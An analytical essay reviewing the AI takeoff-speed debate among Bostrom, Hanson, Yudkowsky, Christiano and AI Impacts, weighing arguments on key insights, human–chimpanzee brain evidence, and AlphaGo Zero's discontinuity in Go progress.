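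A critic in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion replied that late key insights are conceivable but seem rare at a large scale, and that one could make the same argument about any project. This seems right about what Bostrom wrote, since his sentence contains nothing specific to intelligence. Another participant suggested a more specific reason, that the correct algorithm might be so unlike machine learning with lots of hardware that it does nothing useful until it suddenly works, but immediately conceded that someone would then have to explain why the algorithm works so abruptly.

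Most of Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff rests on feedback instead. In his worked example, human effort stays at a constant level *c*, and the AI's ability *I* doubles every 18 months. Steady effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as ability rises, so he set it to 1/*I*. The AI then begins to work on itself, with an effort equal to its ability:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

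When *I* reaches *c*, the AI contributes as much as everyone else. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the formula gives infinite ability after 18 months, though physical limits would stop the growth before then.

The example depends on human effort having been constant. Bostrom took the 18 months from the history of computer hardware, combined with progress in software. But *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that costs tend to fall exponentially when production grows exponentially, which suggests that hardware improved because people put increasing effort into it. If so, recalcitrance need not have fallen. With constant recalcitrance, Bostrom's equations give ordinary exponential growth once the AI does all the work. That could still be very fast, but it wouldn't reach infinity on a particular date.

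### Hanson's objection and the replies

In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Hanson wrote that he could not see how one project could get better at improving software than the rest of the world put together. He argued that feedback wouldn't explain it, because better tools also help everyone else make better tools. He thought of intelligence as average ability over many mental tasks, which people achieve with many well-honed modules. A system that was much better at innovation in general would need much better versions of thousands of these modules, far more than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons could produce. He compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between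 reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

Part of this objection applies only to a local rise, in which one project outpaces the world. If the discoverers publish the insight, or rivals soon work it out, AI could jump everywhere at once instead. The claim about modules applies to both local and widespread jumps.

The best reply to that claim was already in Yudkowsky's 2008 posts. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, can make far more kinds of protein than cells were making when ribosomes evolved. Yudkowsky thought it likely that some types of neuron similarly contain fairly general learning methods, which evolution reused for many more problems than they first evolved to solve. So although a mind may need thousands of modules, nobody has to invent each one if a single learning method can produce them all. A better learning method would then improve all of them together.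 Hanson disagreed, arguing that a project could become much better at learning only by improving at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. This may be the most important disagreement in the debate, and unlike most of the others, it could be tested by experiment.

One can also accept that intelligence consists of many modules and still expect a jump. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, written long after the debate, suggests that the human threshold may have depended on many factors, each of which had to be good enough before the whole system worked. The last factor to arrive would then have a large effect even if it was unremarkable. This argument uses the product rule for combining abilities and doesn't require a key insight. According to the page, nobody knows whether AI has such a threshold.

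A reader of Hanson's review argued that some great changes reorganize things that already exist, as the shipping container did for ships, trucks and ports. This is true, but the example supports Hanson's view at least as much. Although the container was a simple idea, it transformed trade only after ports had installed new cranes and the industry had agreed on standard sizes, which took many years.

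### Scoring the predictions

Hanson and Yudkowsky rarely wrote their claims as forecasts, and readers who later tried to score them disagreed about several. These are the clearest:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | No. Language models overtook it without using its knowledge base. |
| Would AI or a computer copy of a human brain come first? | AI | The copy, by a small margin | AI is far ahead. |
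| How much hardware does a human-level mind need? | A 2008 desktop, perhaps a 1996 one | No figure, but hardware drives most progress | Progress since 2012 has depended on huge increases in compute. |
| Would AI designs converge, so that developers could share improvements? | Probably not before takeoff | Yes | Yes. Most developers adopted one neural network design, the transformer. |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | A good architecture can skip much of it | Yes | Mostly yes. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. |

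Hanson's predictions have held up somewhat better overall, mainly because of compute. A reader who believed Yudkowsky about compute in 2008 would have been greatly surprised by the next fifteen years. The other rows are less one-sided than they look. Developers share methods easily, but merging what two separately trained networks have learned is hard, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted. He could also cite AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that mastered Go without training on human games.

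It is harder to judge who was right about the number of insights. Yudkowsky estimated in one place that about ten more were needed, and in another thought that one or two important ones might be enough. Hanson expected many small improvements. Language models fit Hanson's view if one focuses on the many adjustments behind each new model, and Yudkowsky's if one focuses on how simple the underlying design is.

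Some readers objected that deep learning contradicted both men's expectations. Hanson admired Cyc because he expected broad ability to require a lot of separately built knowledge and skill, but systems trained with a single method learned to write, translate and program from raw text. Yudkowsky expected deep ideas about thinking to matter far more than hardware and was dismissive of scaled-up neural networks, but a fairly simple design improved enormously as companies spent more on computing. This objection seems largely correct. Content mattered about as much as Hanson thought, but machines acquired it through a general learning method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's ribosome example.

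Hanson, who expected steady progress, said in the 2019 AI Impacts interview that human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. That forecast already looks much too long. This means that rejecting the key insight argument didn't help Hanson predict the timing well, though it isn't evidence of a jump.

Yudkowsky later blamed AI's dependence on compute on the limits of its researchers, not on a basic fact about computer science. On this view, there is a route to general AI that needs much less compute, but nobody has been clever enough to find it. The success of large training runs can't refute this, since it shows only that the compute-heavy route works. That success does weaken premise 3, because the compute-heavy route may be a substitute for the missing principle.

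## 2008 to 2021: humans and chimpanzees as evidence

Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees outlived his debates with Hanson. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes it as the evidence people usually give for a discontinuity. The argument has five steps:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, with a common ancestor about 6 million years ago.
2. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not many of them in that time. The genes it started from had spread because they helped apes live as apes.
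3. Only humans do science and engineering. The first nuclear plant required physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and natural selection had never favored anyone for skill at these.
4. So the human brain must be very general. Whatever helped people chip handaxes and outwit one another also turned out to work for nuclear engineering.
5. A small change to an ape's mind can therefore buy ability in a huge range of fields at once, and AI researchers might find a similar change.

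In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that the space of possible designs has places where you "move a bump and get a lump of capability".

The timing also looks sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the roughly 7 million years since humans and chimpanzees split with the 500 million since the Cambrian period, when many kinds of animal first appeared. That is 1.4% of the total, and the same share of the 65 years between the Dartmouth workshop and 2021 is about eleven months. The essay calls this comparison forced, and it is, because nothing ties the pace of AI research to the pace of evolution.

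The fifth step is the weakest. A few genes can build a new mechanism, but they can also make an existing organ grow for longer. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments on lab-grown brain tissue in which the cells that produce neurons spent 17.5 hours in one phase of division in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue. Small differences in gene regulation may therefore account for part of the human brain's size. So the small number of changed genes doesn't show whether they built a new mechanism or enlarged the existing brain.

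### Language and culture

Hanson credited humans' lead over chimpanzees to accumulated culture. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but he argued in *Debating Yudkowsky* that language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. Latecomers to farming and industry still gained a great deal, but he argued that chimpanzees never caught up because they couldn't copy humans, or complement their work, well enough to benefit. He thought chimpanzees don't do even simple jobs more because they won't obey than because they lack intelligence. People have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species, and most animals refuse orders they are smart enough to understand.

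Hanson's claim that culture has a threshold is easy to illustrate. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. Counting the inventor, the skill then passes through an average of

1 / (1 − *p*) people

before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 people if *p* is 90%, 20 if it is 95% and 100 if it is 99%. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which draws on work by Lewis and Laland, uses the step from 90% to 95% to argue that culture becomes abruptly more useful as copying improves. A species that gets slightly better at imitation keeps its inventions for much longer and can build on them, and this needs no new principle of thought.

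The best-known experimental evidence comes from *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), in which Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world (space, quantities and causes) and six were social (learning from others, communicating, and working out what someone sees or intends). Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

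| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks overall | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Locating a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Social tasks overall | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills let children absorb the rest of their culture's knowledge. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount in both domains.

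Much of the result comes from one task, learning from a demonstration, which makes up a third of the social score but consisted of only three trials. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees falls from 38 points to about 20. That is still a large difference, and imitation is the skill Hanson's explanation depends on most, but "social intelligence" is probably too broad a name for what the experiment found.

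It is weaker evidence that children and chimpanzees have equal general intelligence. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so toddlers were keeping up with much older animals. Participants could also score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks, which makes real differences harder to see. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes. If the tests barely separate monkeys from apes, a tie between apes and children on the physical half is weak evidence that they are equally intelligent.

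The children did better on three of the four tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore also raised the possibility that the distinctively human ability is understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be much closer to a key insight than a talent for imitation is.

The experiment also counts against the strongest version of Hanson's reply, that humans needed no important change to their brains. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, yet the chimpanzees learned from a demonstration only 10% of the time, so living near human culture isn't enough to make an ape learn as humans do. The results fit well with Hanson's more cautious claim that any improvement in the brain must have helped mainly with spreading innovations.

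History also supports him. People with essentially modern brains lived for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, so most of the present gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees must come from what people accumulated afterwards. Yudkowsky accepted something like this in 2021, when he wrote that building a nuclear plant took additional thinking tools but no new brain design. But he held that the brain was already general enough to use those tools.

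### An enlarged primate brain

A different explanation is that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, tested this by reducing brain tissue to a uniform mixture and estimating the number of cells from samples. She predicted from other primates that a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms would have 93 billion neurons, and the human brain turned out to have 86 billion. A rodent brain of the same weight would have about 12 billion, because rodent species with larger brains have larger neurons, while neuron size hardly changes among primates.

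Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the evidence allows anything from 61 to 99 billion neurons in the human brain. Even 99 billion is only slightly above the prediction for a primate brain enlarged to human size, so the conclusion that humans don't have unusually many neurons for such a brain still holds.

According to Herculano-Houzel, gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about three times as many as gorillas. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* similarly compares rhesus monkeys, chimpanzees and humans, each with about four times as many neurons as the one before. The increase from monkey to chimpanzee had fairly unremarkable consequences, but the same proportional increase from chimpanzee to human led to spaceflight. Herculano-Houzel suggested that ability might rise much faster than the number of neurons, because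 neurons work in combination, and that there might be a threshold, but she had no measurement of either effect. If she is right, a species could leap ahead in ability with no new idea in its design.

The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. But 251 billion of those were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and only about 6 billion were elsewhere. Humans have 16 billion in the cerebral cortex alone.

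Counting only cortical neurons puts humans ahead of elephants, but it also shrinks the human lead over apes. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* gives an estimate of 8.9 billion neurons for the gorilla's cortex, so humans have only 1.8 times as many. An explanation based purely on scale must then use less than a doubling in neurons to explain why humans can do nuclear engineering and gorillas can't. That isn't impossible, but the explanation relies heavily on the threshold.

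Researchers also disagree about whether the proportions changed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old figures by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that put the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and abstract thought, at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel thinks modern measurements have disproved this supposed enlargement. Salisbury (2016) reports that her later research also found the human prefrontal cortex to be a normal size for a primate.

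These counts don't show how the neurons connect. Two brains with the same number of cells in the same places could learn in quite different ways. The scaling data therefore makes a new mechanism less necessary as an explanation, but doesn't rule one out.

Herculano-Houzel also proposed a reason why only humans grew such large brains. Neurons use a lot of energy, and she thinks other primates can't eat enough to support more of them, but cooking got early humans past that limit. On her account, the decisive invention was outside the brain, and its effect was more like making computing power easier to get than like improving an algorithm.

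### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's reply, in *Takeoff speeds*, was compatible with any of these explanations. He argued that chimpanzees are hardly selected for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so there could easily be simple changes that would make them much better at all three but that never evolved. Natural selection doesn't favor a trait for benefits that only distant descendants will get. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group.

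AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If a simple change makes a system far more useful, somebody will probably make it early, while the rest of the system is still crude. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs ever better products but forgets to set up a sales department. When the chief executive creates one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. A company that had cared about sales all along would have grown more steadily.

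Christiano added that the more probable this story is, the less anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose you give the story a 50% chance before looking at the evidence, and that if true it would produce a leap like the human one even though intelligence improves smoothly under steady selection. Then a leap is at least half as likely on the smooth view as on the view that intelligence comes in lumps, so seeing one can at most double the odds in favor of lumps. If you give the story only a 10% chance, the odds could rise tenfold. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward cases often deserve low prior probabilities, so the two disagree largely about how probable the story is.

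According to AI Impacts, Christiano's position implies that if evolution had selected for human-like success, it could have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were recognizably like people but somewhat worse at what people do. This prediction is hard to test, but someone who believes in a sharp threshold should expect it to be false.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* raises what seems to be the best objection, that AI researchers could overlook simple changes too. People might not have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example, and the AI field dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*. Developers may also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, roughly as evolution produced humans capable of engineering without selecting for it directly.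 The essay gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make some animal much better at culture, and only a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue all simple, powerful changes to their AIs.

A commenter on the essay replied that Christiano's argument is about what is being optimized for, and doesn't require people to be better optimizers than evolution. This is partly right. Wanting a useful system leads developers to exploit improvements they know about, but it does much less to help them think of one that nobody has imagined, which is the kind the key insight argument is about.

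### Yudkowsky's answer in 2021

Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had not been optimizing for usefulness and that AI developers were. He expected the path to look somewhat different as a result, and mentioned the 2020 language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero as attempts to get generality on purpose. But he thought Christiano had drawn the wrong conclusion. He argued that the human case shows what designs exist, whatever selection favored. A design near the chimpanzee's can handle vastly more subjects, and evolution reached it without passing through species that were 95% as general and had 10% of the impact.

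He gave a rough example of what the addition might have been. Chimpanzees already have perception, concepts, and memory for events and skills, and adding some capacity for reflection would perhaps produce a human. He offered this to make the idea concrete, without evidence that reflection was the missing part.

Yudkowsky seems right that how the design arose doesn't affect whether it exists. If a brain shaped by stone tools and social rivalry can learn nuclear physics, then very general learning is possible, and a theory of intelligence in which every subject needs its own evolved module is very hard to defend. Christiano's reply doesn't dispute this, and his argument doesn't require him to.

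The claim about the path is much less secure. Every species between the common ancestor and modern humans is extinct, which makes the change look more abrupt than it was. *Homo erectus* spread over much of the Old World and probably had some language, though no mathematics. A species' impact on the world is also a poor guide to its generality. Modern humans had very little impact for most of their existence, so an observer who judged them by it 50,000 years ago would have badly underrated them.

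Even if evolution's path did contain a sharp step, AI might take a different one, as Yudkowsky also acknowledged. He thought that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks through many small adjustments, could cover wide areas by memorizing shallow patterns at a rate evolution can't match. He also found it very plausible that AI would first become general in a form simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he rejected the inference that its abilities would grow smoothly.

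### Scale, culture or a new mechanism

If the human difference is mainly scale, it supports premise 1, that a few general principles account for most of general intelligence, because monkeys, apes and people share one basic design. It also makes it less likely that the step from ape to human involved the missing principle of premise 2. Researchers could still lack something that every primate has, and in 2021 Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was less deeply general than a chimpanzee. But once researchers had a design as good as an ape's, they would need more compute rather than another discovery, which is close to the scaling hypothesis.

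If the difference between humans and chimpanzees is mainly cultural, that weakens premise 3, that systems without the insight are far weaker, because most of the human lead comes from accumulated knowledge rather than from any one untaught mind. It also bears on premise 5, because an AI can start with the culture that humans had to build slowly. But by 2021 language models were already learning from human writing, and larger models learned from it better, so developers had begun using that culture well before anyone had general AI.

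The human case would be direct evidence for a key insight only if human abilities came from a new mechanism. Such a mechanism would support premise 1 and show that premise 3 held among apes, although engineers might have substitutes that evolution never found. Premise 2 would still need its own argument, because programmers might already have a mechanism that was new to apes. A new mechanism would also give little support to premise 4, that the insight works at nearly full strength when it first appears. Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial social skills probably appeared after the *Homo erectus* of one to two million years ago, and people with those skills made stone tools for most of the time since then.

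## 2017: what AlphaGo Zero was taken to show

In October 2017 Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their 2008 argument, which had used apes and imaginary companies as examples. This time they argued about a real AI system, AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that taught itself Go.

The first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The second defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016, and the third, Master, defeated the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than all three, but people who followed the takeoff debate were more interested in how little human knowledge had gone into it.

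### How it learned

AlphaGo Zero had a single neural network. Given a position, the network produced a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It started with random settings, so at first it played at random. Training then repeated four steps:

1. Before each move, the program explored many possible continuations. It favored moves that the network rated as probable, that had led to good positions so far, or that it had rarely examined. The network judged the position at the end of each line.
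2. This search produced a new set of probabilities, π, based on how often it had visited each move. These usually picked out much stronger moves than the network did alone. The program chose moves for both players from them.
3. When the game ended, the rules determined the result, *z*.
4. The program adjusted the network to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*, then played more games with the improved network.

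*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives the quantity that the adjustments make as small as possible:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + a penalty on large network weights

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search changes these to 20%, 70% and 10% after looking ahead. The middle term is then about 1.18. If the network learns to produce the search's probabilities without looking ahead, the term falls to its minimum of 0.80. The next search starts from these better probabilities and usually improves on them again, giving the network a stronger player to imitate.

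In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) list what DeepMind removed from earlier versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero studied no human games, whereas earlier versions began with thousands. Its only input was the stones on the board, without the hand-designed features that earlier versions also received. It used a single network to choose moves and predict the winner, instead of two. It also did not play fast random games to the end, which earlier versions did to help estimate who was ahead.

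### Results in Go, chess and shogi

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0. By then it had played almost 5 million games against itself, according to a press release from Nature Asia. A 40-day run produced a program that beat Master 89–11.

In the 100–0 match, AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's specialized chips, called TPUs, and its opponent ran on 48. These figures cover only the hardware used for playing, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that the new method needed little computing power. Training such a program takes far more. For the successor, AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

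AlphaZero followed in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Go suits this kind of network unusually well, because its rules are the same all over the board and a position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. Chess and shogi lack these symmetries, so AlphaZero stopped relying on them, and it also allowed for draws. The settings were otherwise almost identical for all three games. Each match had 100 games.

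| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. According to the paper, it took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol at Go, though DeepMind (2018) later put this at 30 hours. Stockfish examined 70 million chess positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

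Chess players objected to the match conditions. ChessBase's *the full alphazero paper is published at long last* mentions complaints about Stockfish's small memory allowance and the fixed minute per move. DeepMind then held a longer match in which Stockfish had a powerful configuration and managed its own time. AlphaZero won 574.5 to 425.5, as McGourty (2018) reported in *AlphaZero really is that good*.

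The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. This is true of the method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play shogi.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the program supported his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to depend mainly on content, but AlphaGo Zero used nothing people had learned about Go over centuries, and it played better as a result. It also didn't need a market of companies supplying components, which Hanson had expected to keep any one lab from getting far ahead. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI improving its own design.

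The first point needs a qualification, because most of the improvement came from better methods rather than from discarding human knowledge. On DeepMind's rating scale, the version that beat Lee Sedol scored 3,739, Master about 4,800 and the final AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master, which had started from human games, already had nearly three-quarters of the total gain. Discarding human knowledge did no harm and may have helped. These results still favor architecture over content, though less dramatically than Yudkowsky's description suggests.

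Hanson replied that the debate was about a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, rather than one narrow task. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting methods and linear regression, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most real software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity, so Hanson doubted that even the last missing tool would give its discoverers a decisive lead. He thought the best evidence would be how complex strong and broad systems are, and the human brain seemed complex to him.

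Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero is little evidence of how many tools general intelligence needs. But it differs somewhat from another sorting method, because it replaced parts that DeepMind's own engineers had recently thought worth including. That is some evidence that people overestimate how much hand-built complexity a hard task requires. A reader suggested that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would strongly support Yudkowsky, and Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence. AlphaZero added two games to that record within two months, although both were board games.

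Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against its progress. He concluded that reality was further from Hanson's position than his own view was.

### Was it a discontinuity?

The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs then took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. They improved much faster toward the end of that period.

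Christiano tried to measure it during his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. He put the earlier trend at about 200 rating points a year (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games) and the final AlphaGo Zero at about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five years, which puts it 11 years ahead of schedule. The same assumptions give a figure for each version:

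| Version | Date | Rating | Years ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 3 |
| Beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 5 |
| Master | May 2017 | about 4,800 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | October 2017 | 5,185 | 11 |

Eleven years is just enough for a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, but only if all four versions count as a single advance. The largest step between versions, from the one that played Lee Sedol to Master, gained about four years on the trend. AlphaGo Zero gained less than two years on Master.

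Christiano thought even the total was somewhat inflated. He attributed at least two years to more powerful hardware during play, and noted that ratings based on games between related programs exaggerate differences among the strongest ones. These adjustments lowered his estimate to seven to nine years, although his best guess overall was about ten. He had started the discussion with an estimate of five or six years, and conceded that ten was a lot bigger.

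Hardware can't explain most of the rise in playing strength, although it did change. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that one event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in its match against Fan Hui eleven months later. But *performance trends in ai* (2017) points out that in AlphaGo's data, exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear growth in rating. The two strongest versions also played on far fewer chips than the one that beat Lee Sedol.

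Christiano argued more broadly that DeepMind's large, well-funded team could find many improvements quickly because few people had worked on Go programs before, and they had spent little money. He expected jumps like this mostly in neglected areas. He thought general AI would attract enormous investment before it arrived, so whoever built it would be competing with an industry that had already made the easy improvements.

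Chess gives a rough test of this, because programmers had worked on it intensively for decades. AlphaZero's score of 574.5 out of 1,000 against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 50 rating points. Frequent draws make leads in chess look smaller than leads in Go, but the contrast is still large and supports Christiano's view. A reader of Yudkowsky's post estimated, on very rough assumptions, that Stockfish might have gained 240 points if it had as much processing power as AlphaZero. That estimate probably understates the new method's advantage, since AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. When Christiano asked about the chess trend, Yudkowsky said he would expect a jump around AlphaZero, but added that DeepMind had been aiming for generality in chess, not maximum strength.

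Yudkowsky responded mainly that, after any surprise, somebody can find a measure on which it looks almost normal. He didn't recall AI researchers announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that they were about to overtake the best professionals. Christiano answered that his trend line came from data published before AlphaGo. That addresses the charge that he chose the measure afterwards, but it doesn't show that anyone using the trend would have predicted the result. Yudkowsky's own view didn't predict the result any better, since skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo about a 20% chance against Lee Sedol and he hadn't disagreed.

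He also cited AlphaGo as evidence that small technical differences can produce large differences in performance, since it contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go. This seems right, and Christiano's explanation doesn't refute it, because a well-funded team still had to find a combination that worked. But if the ingredients were mostly familiar, AlphaGo is a better example of combining known ideas successfully than of discovering a single new principle.

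By the end, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that much of their disagreement was over whether general AI would arrive like an invention or like progress across an industry. Christiano thought inventions usually have their largest effects only after an industry has formed around them. Yudkowsky expected general AI to be an exception. Go can't settle this because superhuman Go was never valuable enough to create an industry.

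### A closed world with perfect feedback

AlphaGo Zero's method depended heavily on the nature of Go. The program could look ahead because the rules specify exactly what each move does to the board, and it could learn from every game because the rules also specify who won. It played five million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. The same method would learn almost nothing in three days if each attempt took a day in a laboratory.

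Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He pointed out that people had the same closed game with the same clear results, and still needed centuries to learn to play it well. He asked those who thought the wider world would be much harder for AI to learn to state that assumption explicitly and watch for evidence against it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks self-play makes Go trivial, but a weaker one to a reader who observed that most of what people know comes from other people. Someone who has never been to China can't work out facts about it from first principles, however good their learning method is.

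AlphaGo Zero did not show that content is unimportant. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players use, later came to prefer some of its own, and stored them all in its network. It knew more about Go than any person, but it had learned this by a simple method, so nobody had to supply the knowledge. This is strong evidence against the idea that a difficult skill must be assembled from hand-built parts, at least where a program can simulate every action exactly and score every attempt without error. Most paid work has neither an exact simulator nor an undisputed final score. Developers later used reinforcement learning on language models too, and the clearest successes were on problems whose answers a computer can check.

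## 2018 to 2021: the case against a decisive insight, and Yudkowsky's answer

In February 2018, two months after DeepMind announced AlphaZero, Christiano and AI Impacts each published arguments against a sudden jump to general AI. In his essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano reasoned mainly from how people develop technology. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a discontinuity and reasoned mainly from how rarely any technology advances in a sudden jump. Yudkowsky answered Christiano in September 2021.

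### Christiano on the "secret sauce"

Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with 3 or 4% when he and Yudkowsky discussed the forecast, so even his slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much.

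A missing key insight would break this reasoning, because the AI that came just before it might be nearly useless. Christiano called such an insight "secret sauce". In passages that he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, he gave two reasons for doubting that it exists. First, such jumps seemed uncommon in the history of technology, and he saw no reason to expect more of them in AI. Second, past applications of AI, which he considered the closest comparison, had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked people who disagreed to name their best historical examples.

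The record of past AI applications is weaker evidence against a decisive insight than it seems. If general AI needs an insight that nobody has found, every AI application so far works without it, so the record would look much the same whether or not the insight exists. The record does show that new ideas in AI have usually brought moderate gains, which is some evidence that the next one will too.

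Christiano's other argument was about universality, the ability to learn more or less anything given enough time. He thought that designers want useful systems, so if universality is very valuable, they will give up speed or spend more money to get a crude form of it early. He therefore rejected the intuitive picture of weak AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks each year, in which the AI becomes universal and suddenly takes off once the handicap is gone.

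Suppose the first universal system costs $1,000 to do work that a person does for $50, and that its price halves every year. Few people would use it at first, but everyone in the field would know it worked, and it would become cheaper than a person after a little over four years.

AI Impacts made a similar economic point with an imaginary gun. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 meters a second than if they travel just under. Manufacturers whose guns reach 100 meters a second will then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to pass the threshold. If they succeed, bullet speed may jump, but value for money won't rise much, because the better gun costs so much more. AI Impacts said it didn't know how well the evidence supports this theory.

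Both arguments assume that somebody knows how to achieve the valuable property. Christiano recognized this, and said the question was whether there is some ingredient without which people can't achieve universality, however hard they try. He thought there wasn't, for the historical reasons he had already given. His point about universality therefore adds little to the case against premise 2, that a principle is still undiscovered. It is a better argument against premise 4, that the insight works at nearly full strength from the start, because developers will adopt a crude version as soon as it has any value.

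He also believed that people could already build a universal AI if they tried, but that it would be so slow that nobody bothers. He said this argument was too complicated for the essay and that his case didn't depend on it. Yudkowsky couldn't tell what conclusion it was meant to support. It seems to imply that only efficiency is missing, which people could improve gradually, but a lot depends on how slow the system would be. Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI is arguably universal in this sense, and it would need an astronomical amount of computing to make a single decision. Getting from there to a practical system could easily require a key insight.

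### AI Impacts on "one algorithm"

AI Impacts called its version of the key insight argument "one algorithm". If intelligence is simple and researchers still lack the algorithm, finding it might cause a discontinuity.

AI Impacts replied that large discontinuities are rare even though society has invented many simple things. Even if simple inventions cause more than their share of discontinuities, any one of them is unlikely to cause one. AI Impacts knew of no strong reason to believe that intelligence is simpler than anything people have invented so far. It said it would find the argument compelling given such a reason, along with evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps and that earlier searches had missed them.

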